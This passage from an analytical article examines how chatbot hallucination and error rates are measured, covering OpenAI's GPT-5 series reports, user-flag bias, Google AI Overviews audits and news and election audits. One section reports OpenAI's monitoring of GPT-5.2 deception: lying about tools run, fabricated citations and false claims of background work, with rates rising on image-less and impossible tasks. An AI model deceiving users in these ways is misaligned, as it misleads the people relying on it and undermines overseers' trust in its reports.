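| Exclusions | Each kind of conversation left out, and its share of traffic | The sample is huge, but there is no figure for what was removed |
| Unit | Claims, responses, conversations or users, and how serious an error must be | A bare "hallucination rate", or a claim-level rate compared with a rival's response-level rate |
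| Denominator | All responses or only fact-bearing ones, and the fact-bearing share | The rate falls when people start using the chatbot for more creative writing |
| Product settings | Model, reasoning effort, search, memory and attachments | The publisher names a model but not the product or plan that people use |
| Grader validation | Sensitivity and specificity on similar responses, with the number of labels | A single agreement percentage, or only the name of the grading model |
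| Correction | Both the flagged rate and the corrected rate | The published rate is just the share of responses flagged, and may be no higher than the grader's false-flag rate |
| Interval | A margin that includes uncertainty about the grader | The rate has a decimal place but no sample size, or the margin shrinks toward zero as the sample grows |
| Weights | The weights, and the error rate and traffic share for each topic | A "risk-adjusted" score that nobody else can recalculate |
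| Date | When the conversations took place and when the grader checked them | A percentage improvement on "the previous model", with no period or starting rate |

An improvement can look larger or smaller depending on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per response. Reporting only the 23% figure would be accurate but would mislead most users about how much had changed for them.

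Test settings often appear in the small print. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on a set of ChatGPT queries, with search on and reasoning effort at its maximum. People who use a lower setting may not see the same improvement. The announcement also warns that the models used to detect errors may make mistakes, but it doesn't estimate how many.

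An unvalidated grader can miss a problem entirely. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for automated agents in a live product that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover an error rate from zero flags. The researchers estimate that if such a grader flagged one response in ten, the true rate could be 29% to 56%, but they offer this only as a rough illustration.

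OpenAI reports a 4.5% claim-level error rate for gpt-5-thinking with browsing on, and describes the prompts as representative of production conversations. But the system card's section on hallucinations gives no sample dates, exclusions, interval or correction, and the only validation it gives for the grader is the 75% agreement with human checkers. If that 4.5% is the share of claims the grader flagged, the true rate would be 1.9% with a claim-level sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.97, or 6.6% with a sensitivity of 0.40 and specificity of 0.98.

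## Error rates measured so far on real conversations

In August and December 2025, OpenAI published absolute error rates for prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. Its later announcements mostly report each model's improvement over the last one on conversations picked for their difficulty. Outside researchers have also measured errors in real conversations, but with older models or narrower products.

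### GPT-5 at launch

The 4.5% figure for gpt-5-thinking comes from a chart that covers four models, all with browsing on. OpenAI gives the first three columns of numbers below, and the last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
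| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The second row matters most for ordinary use because OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the model that answers most questions. Its error rates were more than double those of gpt-5-thinking. If gpt-5-main wrote three-quarters of all replies, about 9.9% of replies would have contained a major error. This estimate is rough because the router sent harder questions to gpt-5-thinking, while the chart compares the models on the same kind of prompt.

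The response-level column leaves out minor errors. The share of gpt-5-thinking's responses with any error was at least 4.8% and at most 34%, which it would reach if the wrong claims, averaging 0.34 per response, were all in different responses. For gpt-5-main, the range is 12% to 63%. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses with any error, which is the figure a user who cares about every mistake would want.

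OpenAI graded answers to prompts "representative of" real conversations, which isn't quite the same as grading the replies that users received. It has graded real replies for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user. In early tests of gpt-5-main on live traffic, it found in a random sample of replies that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The company can therefore sample real replies and separate them by plan, but it published no such figure for factual errors.

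The choice of prompts also made a large difference. OpenAI reports that 0.7% to 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on two public benchmarks, again with browsing on. LongFact consists of prompts for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, and FActScore consists of prompts for biographies of notable people. The web covers such subjects well, which probably helps a model that can search. The grader for these benchmarks also skipped claims that weren't relevant to the prompt, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. SimpleQA exaggerates everyday error, but these benchmarks would have understated gpt-5-thinking's error rate on ordinary prompts by a factor of at least four.

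### The same model, measured again

In December 2025 OpenAI described the GPT-5.2 test in almost the same words, with representative prompts, a grader with web access, and the same two kinds of rate, claim-level and response-level. It showed the values in charts. Lyubimova, in *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, gives the values for three models with browsing on. In *GPT‑5.2*, stephenvantran (2025) reports a third set of values from Mashable and calls them average hallucination rates. They appear to be response-level rates with browsing off.

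| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims, browsing on | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Responses with a major error, browsing on | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Responses with an error, browsing off | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

In its launch announcement for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers were free of errors with search and 87.3% without it, which matches the error rates of 8.8% and 12.7% in the table. For GPT-5.2, the announcement implies error rates of 6.1% and 12.0%, slightly higher than in the secondary reports. It doesn't list GPT-5 Thinking, so the 1.1% and 7.3% for that model come only from Lyubimova's article, although the match for GPT-5.1 makes a misreading unlikely.

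If those two numbers are right, they are the best evidence so far of how much a published rate depends on how it was measured. Between August and December, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A real change in accuracy would normally move both rates in the same direction.

Every response with a major error contains at least one wrong claim, so the December figures imply at least 6.6 claims per response (7.3 ÷ 1.1). The August figures imply about 7.5. If responses still averaged 7.5 claims in December, nearly every wrong claim must have been a major error and the only wrong claim in its response, which is hard to believe. More likely, the newer grader split answers into many more claims, which lowers the claim-level rate by enlarging the total, and was stricter about what counts as major. The prompts may also have changed.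 OpenAI notes that it tests the latest versions of its older models, but it doesn't explain the difference.

Comparing figures across the two documents would therefore be badly misleading:

| | GPT-5 (August test) to GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 (December test) to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 82% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Responses with a major error | 21% more | 21% fewer |

The labels are also inconsistent. The launch announcement gives the share of "answers without errors", but its figure for GPT-5.1 is the same as the one Lyubimova gives for answers with no *major* error. The announcement's figure may well include answers with minor errors, such as a wrong middle initial.

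The announcement's headline improvement, 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1, also depends on search. Without search, OpenAI measured a drop from 12.7% to 12.0%, a relative reduction of about 6%. OpenAI also warns that its research environment may differ slightly from ChatGPT.

### Five topics below 1%

OpenAI also used a model to sort the December prompts by topic. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five topics OpenAI reports: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events and news.

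This rate is apparently a share of claims, and the model's claim-level rate across all prompts was about 0.8%, so these topics may be no safer than the rest. The share of responses with an error is also higher than the share of wrong claims. If a response makes 7.5 claims and each independently has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, about 6% of responses contain an error. Someone who asks a tax question every working day would then get a wrong statement about once every three or four weeks. Medicine isn't among the five topics. OpenAI tests it with HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria and doesn't produce an error rate.

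### Deception rates

OpenAI also measured how often GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in production traffic, which is different from how often it made factual errors. The deception rate was 1.6%, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. The traffic came from tests in which some real users got the new model before its release, so this measurement is closer to what people experienced than the factual error rates are.

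Deception here differs from factual error because it means the answer doesn't match the model's own reasoning or actions. OpenAI's monitor therefore reads the model's written reasoning to look for lies about which tools the model ran, made-up facts or citations, answers that sound more confident than the reasoning, and false claims to be working in the background.

A sincere mistake about a tax threshold is an error but not deception, while a made-up citation is usually both. Because errors and deception overlap, adding the 1.6% to the factual error rate, or subtracting it, would not give a correct total.

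The deception results also show that an average over production traffic can hide increases in particular situations. GPT-5.2's overall deception rate fell to about a fifth of GPT-5.1's, but in some unusual situations it was deceptive much more often. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and demanded an answer in a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 gave a deceptive answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. On impossible coding tasks, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. OpenAI considers some of this deception benign, since the model was trying to follow the instructions. But users who often forget to attach an image would not have experienced the overall improvement.

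### What OpenAI has published since

The prompts changed in March 2026. The table lists the factuality results from OpenAI's announcements and system cards. Where OpenAI reports separate results for browsing on and off, the table uses those with browsing on.

| Date | Model | Prompts | Result, compared with an earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 26.8% lower hallucination rate |
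| | | User-flagged | 22.5% lower |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | Claims 33% less likely to be false, responses 18% less likely to contain an error |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, responses with an error 3% less common |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| | | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
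| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | "Slightly fewer" errors |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | High-stakes, user-flagged and fact-heavy | Roughly 60% lower error rates on all three |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged | "Substantially fewer" errors |

The change began with OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which introduced both kinds of difficult prompt. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had no section on hallucinations among its baseline safety tests, and the percentages for that model appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* instead. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), which covered a new default model for all ChatGPT users, gave only relative reductions.

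The most informative of these documents is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models. Its main set consists of prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, which is close to the fact-bearing responses that an everyday error rate should cover. The card also covers GPT-5.6 Luna, whose error rates fell by over 60% on high-stakes prompts and roughly 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI generally ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because that is how most people use the product, but it states that the values "do not reflect production prevalence". OpenAI also changed the definition again, so the response-level rate now counts any factual error, whereas the GPT-5.2 card counted only major ones.

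OpenAI has a sensible reason for using hard prompts, because they make improvements easier to detect. Suppose a new model cuts the share of responses with an error from 6% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, a company needs about 8,100 graded responses from each model. On a hard set where the same proportional improvement cuts the rate from 60% to 50%, it needs only about 380 from each. A developer deciding which model to release can reasonably prefer the hard set.

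The percentages also can't reliably be multiplied together, because nothing in the announcements supports the assumption that OpenAI kept the same conversations, grader and unit throughout. Multiplying the shares of errors that remained after the cuts on user-flagged prompts for GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the updated GPT-5.6 Sol (0.775 × 0.627 × 0.4) would suggest that errors fell by 81% in five months, but only if that assumption held.

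OpenAI does publish estimates of how often other kinds of misbehavior occur in ordinary use, which it makes by replaying recent conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy, and predicts 10% less concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5. Privacy filtering would complicate using this method for factual errors. When replay suggested that GPT-5.5 made up facts more often than its predecessor, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was causing false alarms.

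### Why user flags don't give an error rate

A user-flagged conversation is one in which somebody told OpenAI that the answer was wrong. The rate at which this happens depends on more than accuracy:

flag rate = error rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting + mistaken flags

Suppose 5% of replies contain an error, users notice 20% of those errors, and they report 5% of the ones they notice. Out of a million replies, 50,000 would contain an error. Users would notice 10,000 of those and report 500 to OpenAI, which is one in 2,000 of all replies.

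The 20% and 5% are assumptions, though 20% isn't obviously too low. In the Wharton experiments on "cognitive surrender", participants accepted a chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time.

Mistaken flags can easily be as common as real ones. If users wrongly flag one in 2,000 of the 950,000 correct replies, perhaps because they dislike the answer or believe a myth it contradicts, they add 475 mistaken flags to the 500 real ones. Almost half of the flagged conversations would then contain no error.

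The error rate can't be calculated from the flag rate without knowing the other terms in the formula. Ignoring mistaken flags, one flag in 2,000 could result from a 5% error rate if users notice 20% of errors, or from a 10% error rate if they notice only 10%. Trends in flags can also mislead. If a new model makes the same number of errors but users notice half as many because they are subtler, flags for real errors fall by half and the product seems to have improved. A more prominent report button would increase flags and make the product seem worse.

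Flags also overrepresent obvious errors. If users notice 60% of 1,000 obvious errors and 5% of 1,000 subtle ones, and are equally likely to report either kind once they notice it, 92% of the correctly flagged errors will be obvious. People are more likely to act on the subtle errors, so a developer who works through the flags will mostly fix the errors least likely to mislead users.

Conversations selected this way have very high error rates. GPT-5.5's claims on them were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. Taken literally, this means at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since 1.23 times any higher share would exceed 100%. So at least 19% were wrong, compared with the roughly 1% that OpenAI found for similar models on representative prompts.

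thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that selection also favors a new model. Suppose two models each always get 100 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, with only 30 questions that both get wrong. On a test made up of the older model's 100 failures, the older model gets all 100 wrong and the newer one gets 30 wrong, so errors appear to fall by 70% even though the models are equally accurate. The real advantage should be smaller, because models' answers vary between attempts and the flags may come from users of several earlier models. thezvi expects it to be small. But even with this advantage, GPT-5.5's responses contained an error only 3% less often, so GPT-5.5 may have been no more likely than GPT-5.4 to give an error-free response to ordinary prompts.

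Flagged conversations are still useful for checking whether a known mistake has been fixed. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began reporting how often a model repeats the specific error the user flagged, alongside how often it makes any error. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often, but its rate of any error improved only slightly. OpenAI also reports both rates for GPT-6 Astra, and found the largest gains at very low reasoning settings, which most resemble everyday chat.

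### Independent measurements

AuthenHallu is a set of 400 real dialogues between people and chatbots that were checked for hallucinations. At least one was found in 163 of the dialogues, or 41%. Sampling error gives a 95% interval of about 36% to 46%.

The 41% from AuthenHallu is a share of dialogues, not responses, and the models were old. If each dialogue had two replies, the share of replies with a hallucination could be anywhere from 20% (one in each affected dialogue) to 41% (two in each). OpenAI found a major error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses. If errors were independent, 37% of two-reply conversations with GPT-4o would contain at least one. The chatbots in the two studies could therefore be roughly similar in reliability.

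A field test of a Korean financial chatbot found hallucinations in about 21.9% of 2,265 responses. The margin of error is only about 1.7 points if the responses were independent. But the test covered one product and one subject, and people who know they are testing a chatbot may ask harder questions than customers do. The result is good evidence that a chatbot built for financial questions can fail often in real use, but it is little help in estimating how often ChatGPT fails.

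### Why these rates can't be ranked

Put side by side, the published figures look like a league table:

| Rate | Share of what | What counts | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Claims | Any factual error | GPT-5.2 Thinking, browsing on |
| 1.6% | Probably responses | Deception | GPT-5.2 Thinking, live tests |
| 5.8% | Responses | A major factual error | GPT-5.2 Thinking, browsing on |
| 11.6% | Responses | A major factual error | gpt-5-main, browsing on |
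| 21.9% | Responses | Hallucination | Korean financial chatbot |
| 41% | Dialogues | At least one hallucination | Older models in AuthenHallu |

The first three rows describe the same model. Much of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from counting errors per response in one and per claim in the other. The Korean chatbot's 21.9% is more than 20 times GPT-5.2's rate of under 1% on finance and tax. But if GPT-5.2's answers contain about seven claims each, nearly 7% of its responses could contain an error, which would make the Korean chatbot's rate about three times as high. Differences in the questions, the definition of an error and the grader could explain some of the remaining gap, but nobody has measured how much.

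Even the two rows that share a unit and a definition, GPT-5.2 Thinking at 5.8% and gpt-5-main at 11.6%, come from tests four months apart. GPT-5 Thinking's response-level rate rose by half between those tests. If gpt-5-main's rate had risen by the same proportion, it would have been nearly 18% in December, three times GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate instead of twice.

Comparisons between models in the same chart are much safer, because OpenAI tested them on the same prompts with the same grader, although a grader may catch one model's errors more easily than another's. To find out whether ChatGPT is more reliable than the Korean chatbot, somebody would have to ask both the same questions and have the same people judge the answers.

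## Audits of search and news answers

Outside auditors can put the same questions to several products and judge all the answers the same way, without seeing anyone's private chats. But they can't draw those questions at random from what people ask, so each audit's error rate applies to questions that somebody wrote or picked.

### Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times commissioned the best-known audit from Oumi, an AI startup that makes a model for checking other models' claims. Oumi entered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions into Google and recorded the AI Overviews that appeared, first in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote them, and again in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. One model compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer, and Oumi's model checked whether the linked pages supported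 each claim.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported | about 54% | 39% |

(The 54% is calculated from the two figures above it. Oumi reports the 39%.)

The 9% error rate counts only mistakes about the fact that the question asked for, so it leaves out any mistakes in the rest of the overview. For example, The New York Times highlighted an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date.

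The support figures aren't error rates either, because a claim can be true even if the linked page doesn't support it. They may also understate how many overviews are supported, because Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to. Oumi acknowledges that Google may have used other parts of those pages, or sources it didn't list. Oumi checked its support model by hand on 25 accurate overviews and reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. If a false negative means rejecting a supported claim, and an overview makes ten claims, the model would wrongly fail about a quarter of fully supported overviews (1 − 0.97^10).

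*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (The Deep View, 2026) reports Google's objection that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" that is full of errors. The complaint about the benchmark is partly justified, because the roughly 3% of SimpleQA's items that are faulty could account for up to a third of the 9% error rate. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on Google's own cleaned version of it.

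Google's other objection, that people don't search for such things, is harder to answer, but it doesn't show that the true error rate is lower. SimpleQA's obscure questions are harder than most searches, but they are easier than questions about this week's tariffs or a local parking rule because their answers are fixed.

### "Tens of millions of errors an hour"

Many news outlets turned Oumi's result into a count of errors. Popular Science's *Study*, for example, reported tens of millions of questionable answers each hour. The calculation multiplies Google's 5 trillion searches a year by the 9% error rate, which gives 450 billion errors a year, or 51 million an hour. TechRepublic's figure is half that, at 225 billion a year.

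Most searches don't produce an AI Overview, but multiplying all searches by 9% assumes that they all do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found one on about 18% of searches by Pew's US browsing panel in March 2025. Applying that share cuts the estimate to about 9 million an hour. The share may well have grown since then, and it may be different for the 5 trillion searches, which are worldwide.

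The calculation also assumes that overviews are wrong as often for people's searches as for SimpleQA questions, and nobody has shown that. The table gives the number of wrong overviews per hour under different assumptions.

| Searches with an overview | 1% of overviews wrong | 9% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1 million | 9 million | 21 million |
| 50% | 3 million | 26 million | 57 million |
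| 100% | 6 million | 51 million | 114 million |

The total number of errors is surely large, since the smallest figure in the table is a million an hour, but it mostly reflects how many searches Google handles. A rate per user is more informative. People search the web about four times a day on average, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). If 18% of those searches show an overview and 9% of overviews are wrong, the average person gets a wrong one about every 15 days. At an error rate of 1%, that would happen every four or five months.

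### Audits that use real searches

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used queries that people had typed. For 40 days in March and April 2026, they collected trending US searches from Google Trends in 19 categories and ran 55,393 of them in a browser with no history. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of the searches, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

Xu and colleagues then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages it cited. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of claims, and the retrieved text didn't address another 7.0%. In total, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, compared with 33% in Oumi's February test. The two tests used different questions and evidence. Xu and colleagues collected the full content of the cited pages, while Oumi used only the linked passages.

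The 4.1% is the closest of these figures to an error rate, but it measures disagreement with a source, so an overview that repeats a source's mistake isn't counted as wrong. In Oumi's test, Google gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information.

Although 4.1% of claims conflicted with their sources, the share of overviews containing such a claim may be much higher. If the claim count covered all of the roughly 7,600 overviews, they averaged about 13 claims each. About 42% of overviews would then contain at least one conflicting claim if the conflicts were independent, and fewer would if the conflicts clustered in the same overviews.

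Trending searches are atypical because they favor whatever has just become popular and leave out the millions of queries that only a few people make. The headline figures also counted each query once, however many people had typed it. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a narrower audit of 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy, found that the overview and the older highlighted snippet on the same page were inconsistent 33% of the time, though that rate doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

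Pew's panel would be a better sample because common queries count for more in it. Chapekis and colleagues saved the text of the overviews, though they studied clicks, not accuracy. Fact-checking the overviews from a random few thousand of the 12,593 searches that produced one would give an error rate for overviews that ordinary people could have seen, at least for spring 2025.

### News answers from the EBU and the BBC

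*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a large audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Some also asked questions of their own, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers. The broadcasters' journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

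The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. An answer could be counted without containing a false claim, for instance because it gave no sources or too little context, though many news reports treated the 45% as an error rate. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
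|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%. Reading the middle column as an error rate would therefore give the false impression that Gemini was wrong twice as often as the others.

The 20% is much closer to a response-level rate for major errors. It includes wrong facts and altered or invented quotations. Some of the mistakes were basic. For example, when asked in late May who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and also said that he had died on April 21.

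Even the 20% is hard to apply to ordinary use. The questions came from real audience members, but the broadcasters put an instruction in front of them, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Few users write that, and it may have led the assistants to use poor material. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical Radio France segment as though it were serious.

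The rate of significant issues also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Because there were only 30 questions, replacing a few contested ones with simple ones would noticeably lower the average.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so its results can be compared over time. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for that 14-point fall runs from about 6 to 22 points, so some improvement is likely. Significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, and the interval for that change runs from a 13-point fall to a 1-point rise. Gains were clearer in other categories, such as problems with telling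 opinion from fact, which dropped from 12% to 3%.

The BBC also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round to free ones in the second. If the free versions were weaker, the comparison understates the improvement.

### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Voting rules suit an audit well because they usually have an official answer. They are also a hard test, since they differ by state and change between elections.

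de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked 15 practical questions and five leading ones about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Current and former election officials helped check that the practical questions were realistic. The researchers wrote out full answers from official sources, used a model to look for possible faults, and then had seven analysts code each answer to a practical question.

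In English, 29% of the answers to practical questions were flawed: 16% were essentially correct but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. Five of the six models gave Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature as five business days after the election, but the 2026 rule was five calendar days.

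In Spanish, 18% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. Only 55% were both accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. An error rate measured only in English would therefore have been too low for Spanish speakers.

The wording of a question affected what the models disclosed. Utah asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those nine mentioned the signature check. A voter who doesn't know about the rule is more likely to ask the broader question.

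De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate typical performance nationwide. They chose states partly for recent rule changes and lawsuits, where models are most likely to be out of date. The errors were also concentrated, with four of the 150 state questions producing at least 28 of the roughly 270 outdated or inaccurate answers across both languages.

The consultancy Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven products, including two of Google's search features, for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results on November 2, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's story. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day.

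The 13.9% is an average across seven products, and few people use all of them. Claude was wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. An average weighted by use would be closer to the rates for ChatGPT and Google's search features, because far more people see their answers.

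Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI said that "the experiment described" was not representative because it sought to elicit a particular response. That objection applies better to NPR's separate test, in which reporters pressed chatbots to suggest candidates, than to questions about where and when to vote.

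The ISD audit also has an access problem, since it queried five of its six models through developer APIs. Search was turned on, but the models may have lacked the consumer apps' instructions and election safeguards. The June test may also predate some improvements. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company was working with partners to direct people to reliable voting information.

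In an earlier audit, *AI and Elections* (2026), the US democracy group States United tested ChatGPT and Google AI in six states in autumn 2025 and found errors. It tested them again in three of those states in early 2026 and found none.

| Audit | Date | Answers | Outdated or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 497 | ChatGPT 8.2%, Google AI 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 402 | 0% |
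| ISD, English | June 2026 | 900 | 12% |
| ISD, Spanish | June 2026 | 900 | 18% |
| IFPG | October 2026 | Not given | 13.9% |

In early February, Google began answering many election queries with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers in the second round were such lists, which counted in the total even though they contained no prose that could be wrong. Even if the other 323 answers all made claims and were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 0.9%. The table therefore doesn't show that chatbots became perfect in January and then got worse.

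States United also didn't count omissions as errors. ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 88.9% of answers about who was running for governor, but these omissions didn't affect the 0% error rate. ISD would have counted an answer as flawed if it omitted something a voter needed.

The highest election figures came from Forum AI, a company led by Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure, like the EBU's 45%, covers much more than false claims. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026),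 Brown hoped the study would make AI companies more accountable, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data.

Errors about voting can matter a great deal but barely affect a chatbot's overall error rate. Anthropic told NPR that in one week in September, users asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations. Questions about voting logistics may be more common, but a simple random sample of a few thousand conversations would probably contain very few of either kind.

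### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these audits asked each question once per product. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and The Decoder notes that Google's overviews can change between identical searches made seconds apart.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, and staff marked the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

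Asking each question once is enough to estimate an average over many questions. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions wrong on any given day. A one-day audit will find about 100 errors, which gives the right rate. But if the company then retests those 100 questions, about 90 will be answered correctly even if nothing in the product has changed. To show that it has fixed something, the company would have to rerun all 1,000 questions.

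Asking the same questions repeatedly is better for finding out which ones are unreliable, but Full Fact would learn more about the general error rate by asking new ones. Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions makes 1,540 answers per chatbot. If the correlation between answers to the same question were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 0.5 × 69 = 35.5, and the 1,540 answers would give an estimate about as precise as 43 independent answers would.

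### Questions chosen to be difficult

In a separate trial, Full Fact asked three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok a neutral question about each false claim it was about to debunk, and found 39 major errors in five months. Several models, for example, said an AI-generated picture of a broken Ryanair window was real. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers were correct, so the errors can't be turned into a rate.

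These are among the hardest news questions, because a false claim is circulating and the correction often isn't online yet. Some chatbots gave correct answers once the fact check appeared. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the API, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said the chatbot "consistently debunked" the same claims when it retested them on the Gemini website, but Full Fact's corrections may have been available to search by then.

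Chatbots do much better on false claims that fact-checkers have already covered. ISD asked five leading questions per state, mostly about well-known controversies such as voting machines and noncitizen voting. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and affirmed it in 1%. They did worse on vaguer topics, and only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting in North Carolina.

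NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, also builds its prompts around false claims in the news, and some of these prompts treat the falsehood as fact. Chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Part of the rise came from chatbots answering more often. The EBU report quotes NewsGuard's finding that the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to zero over the same year. The rate among answered prompts therefore rose less, from about 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%.

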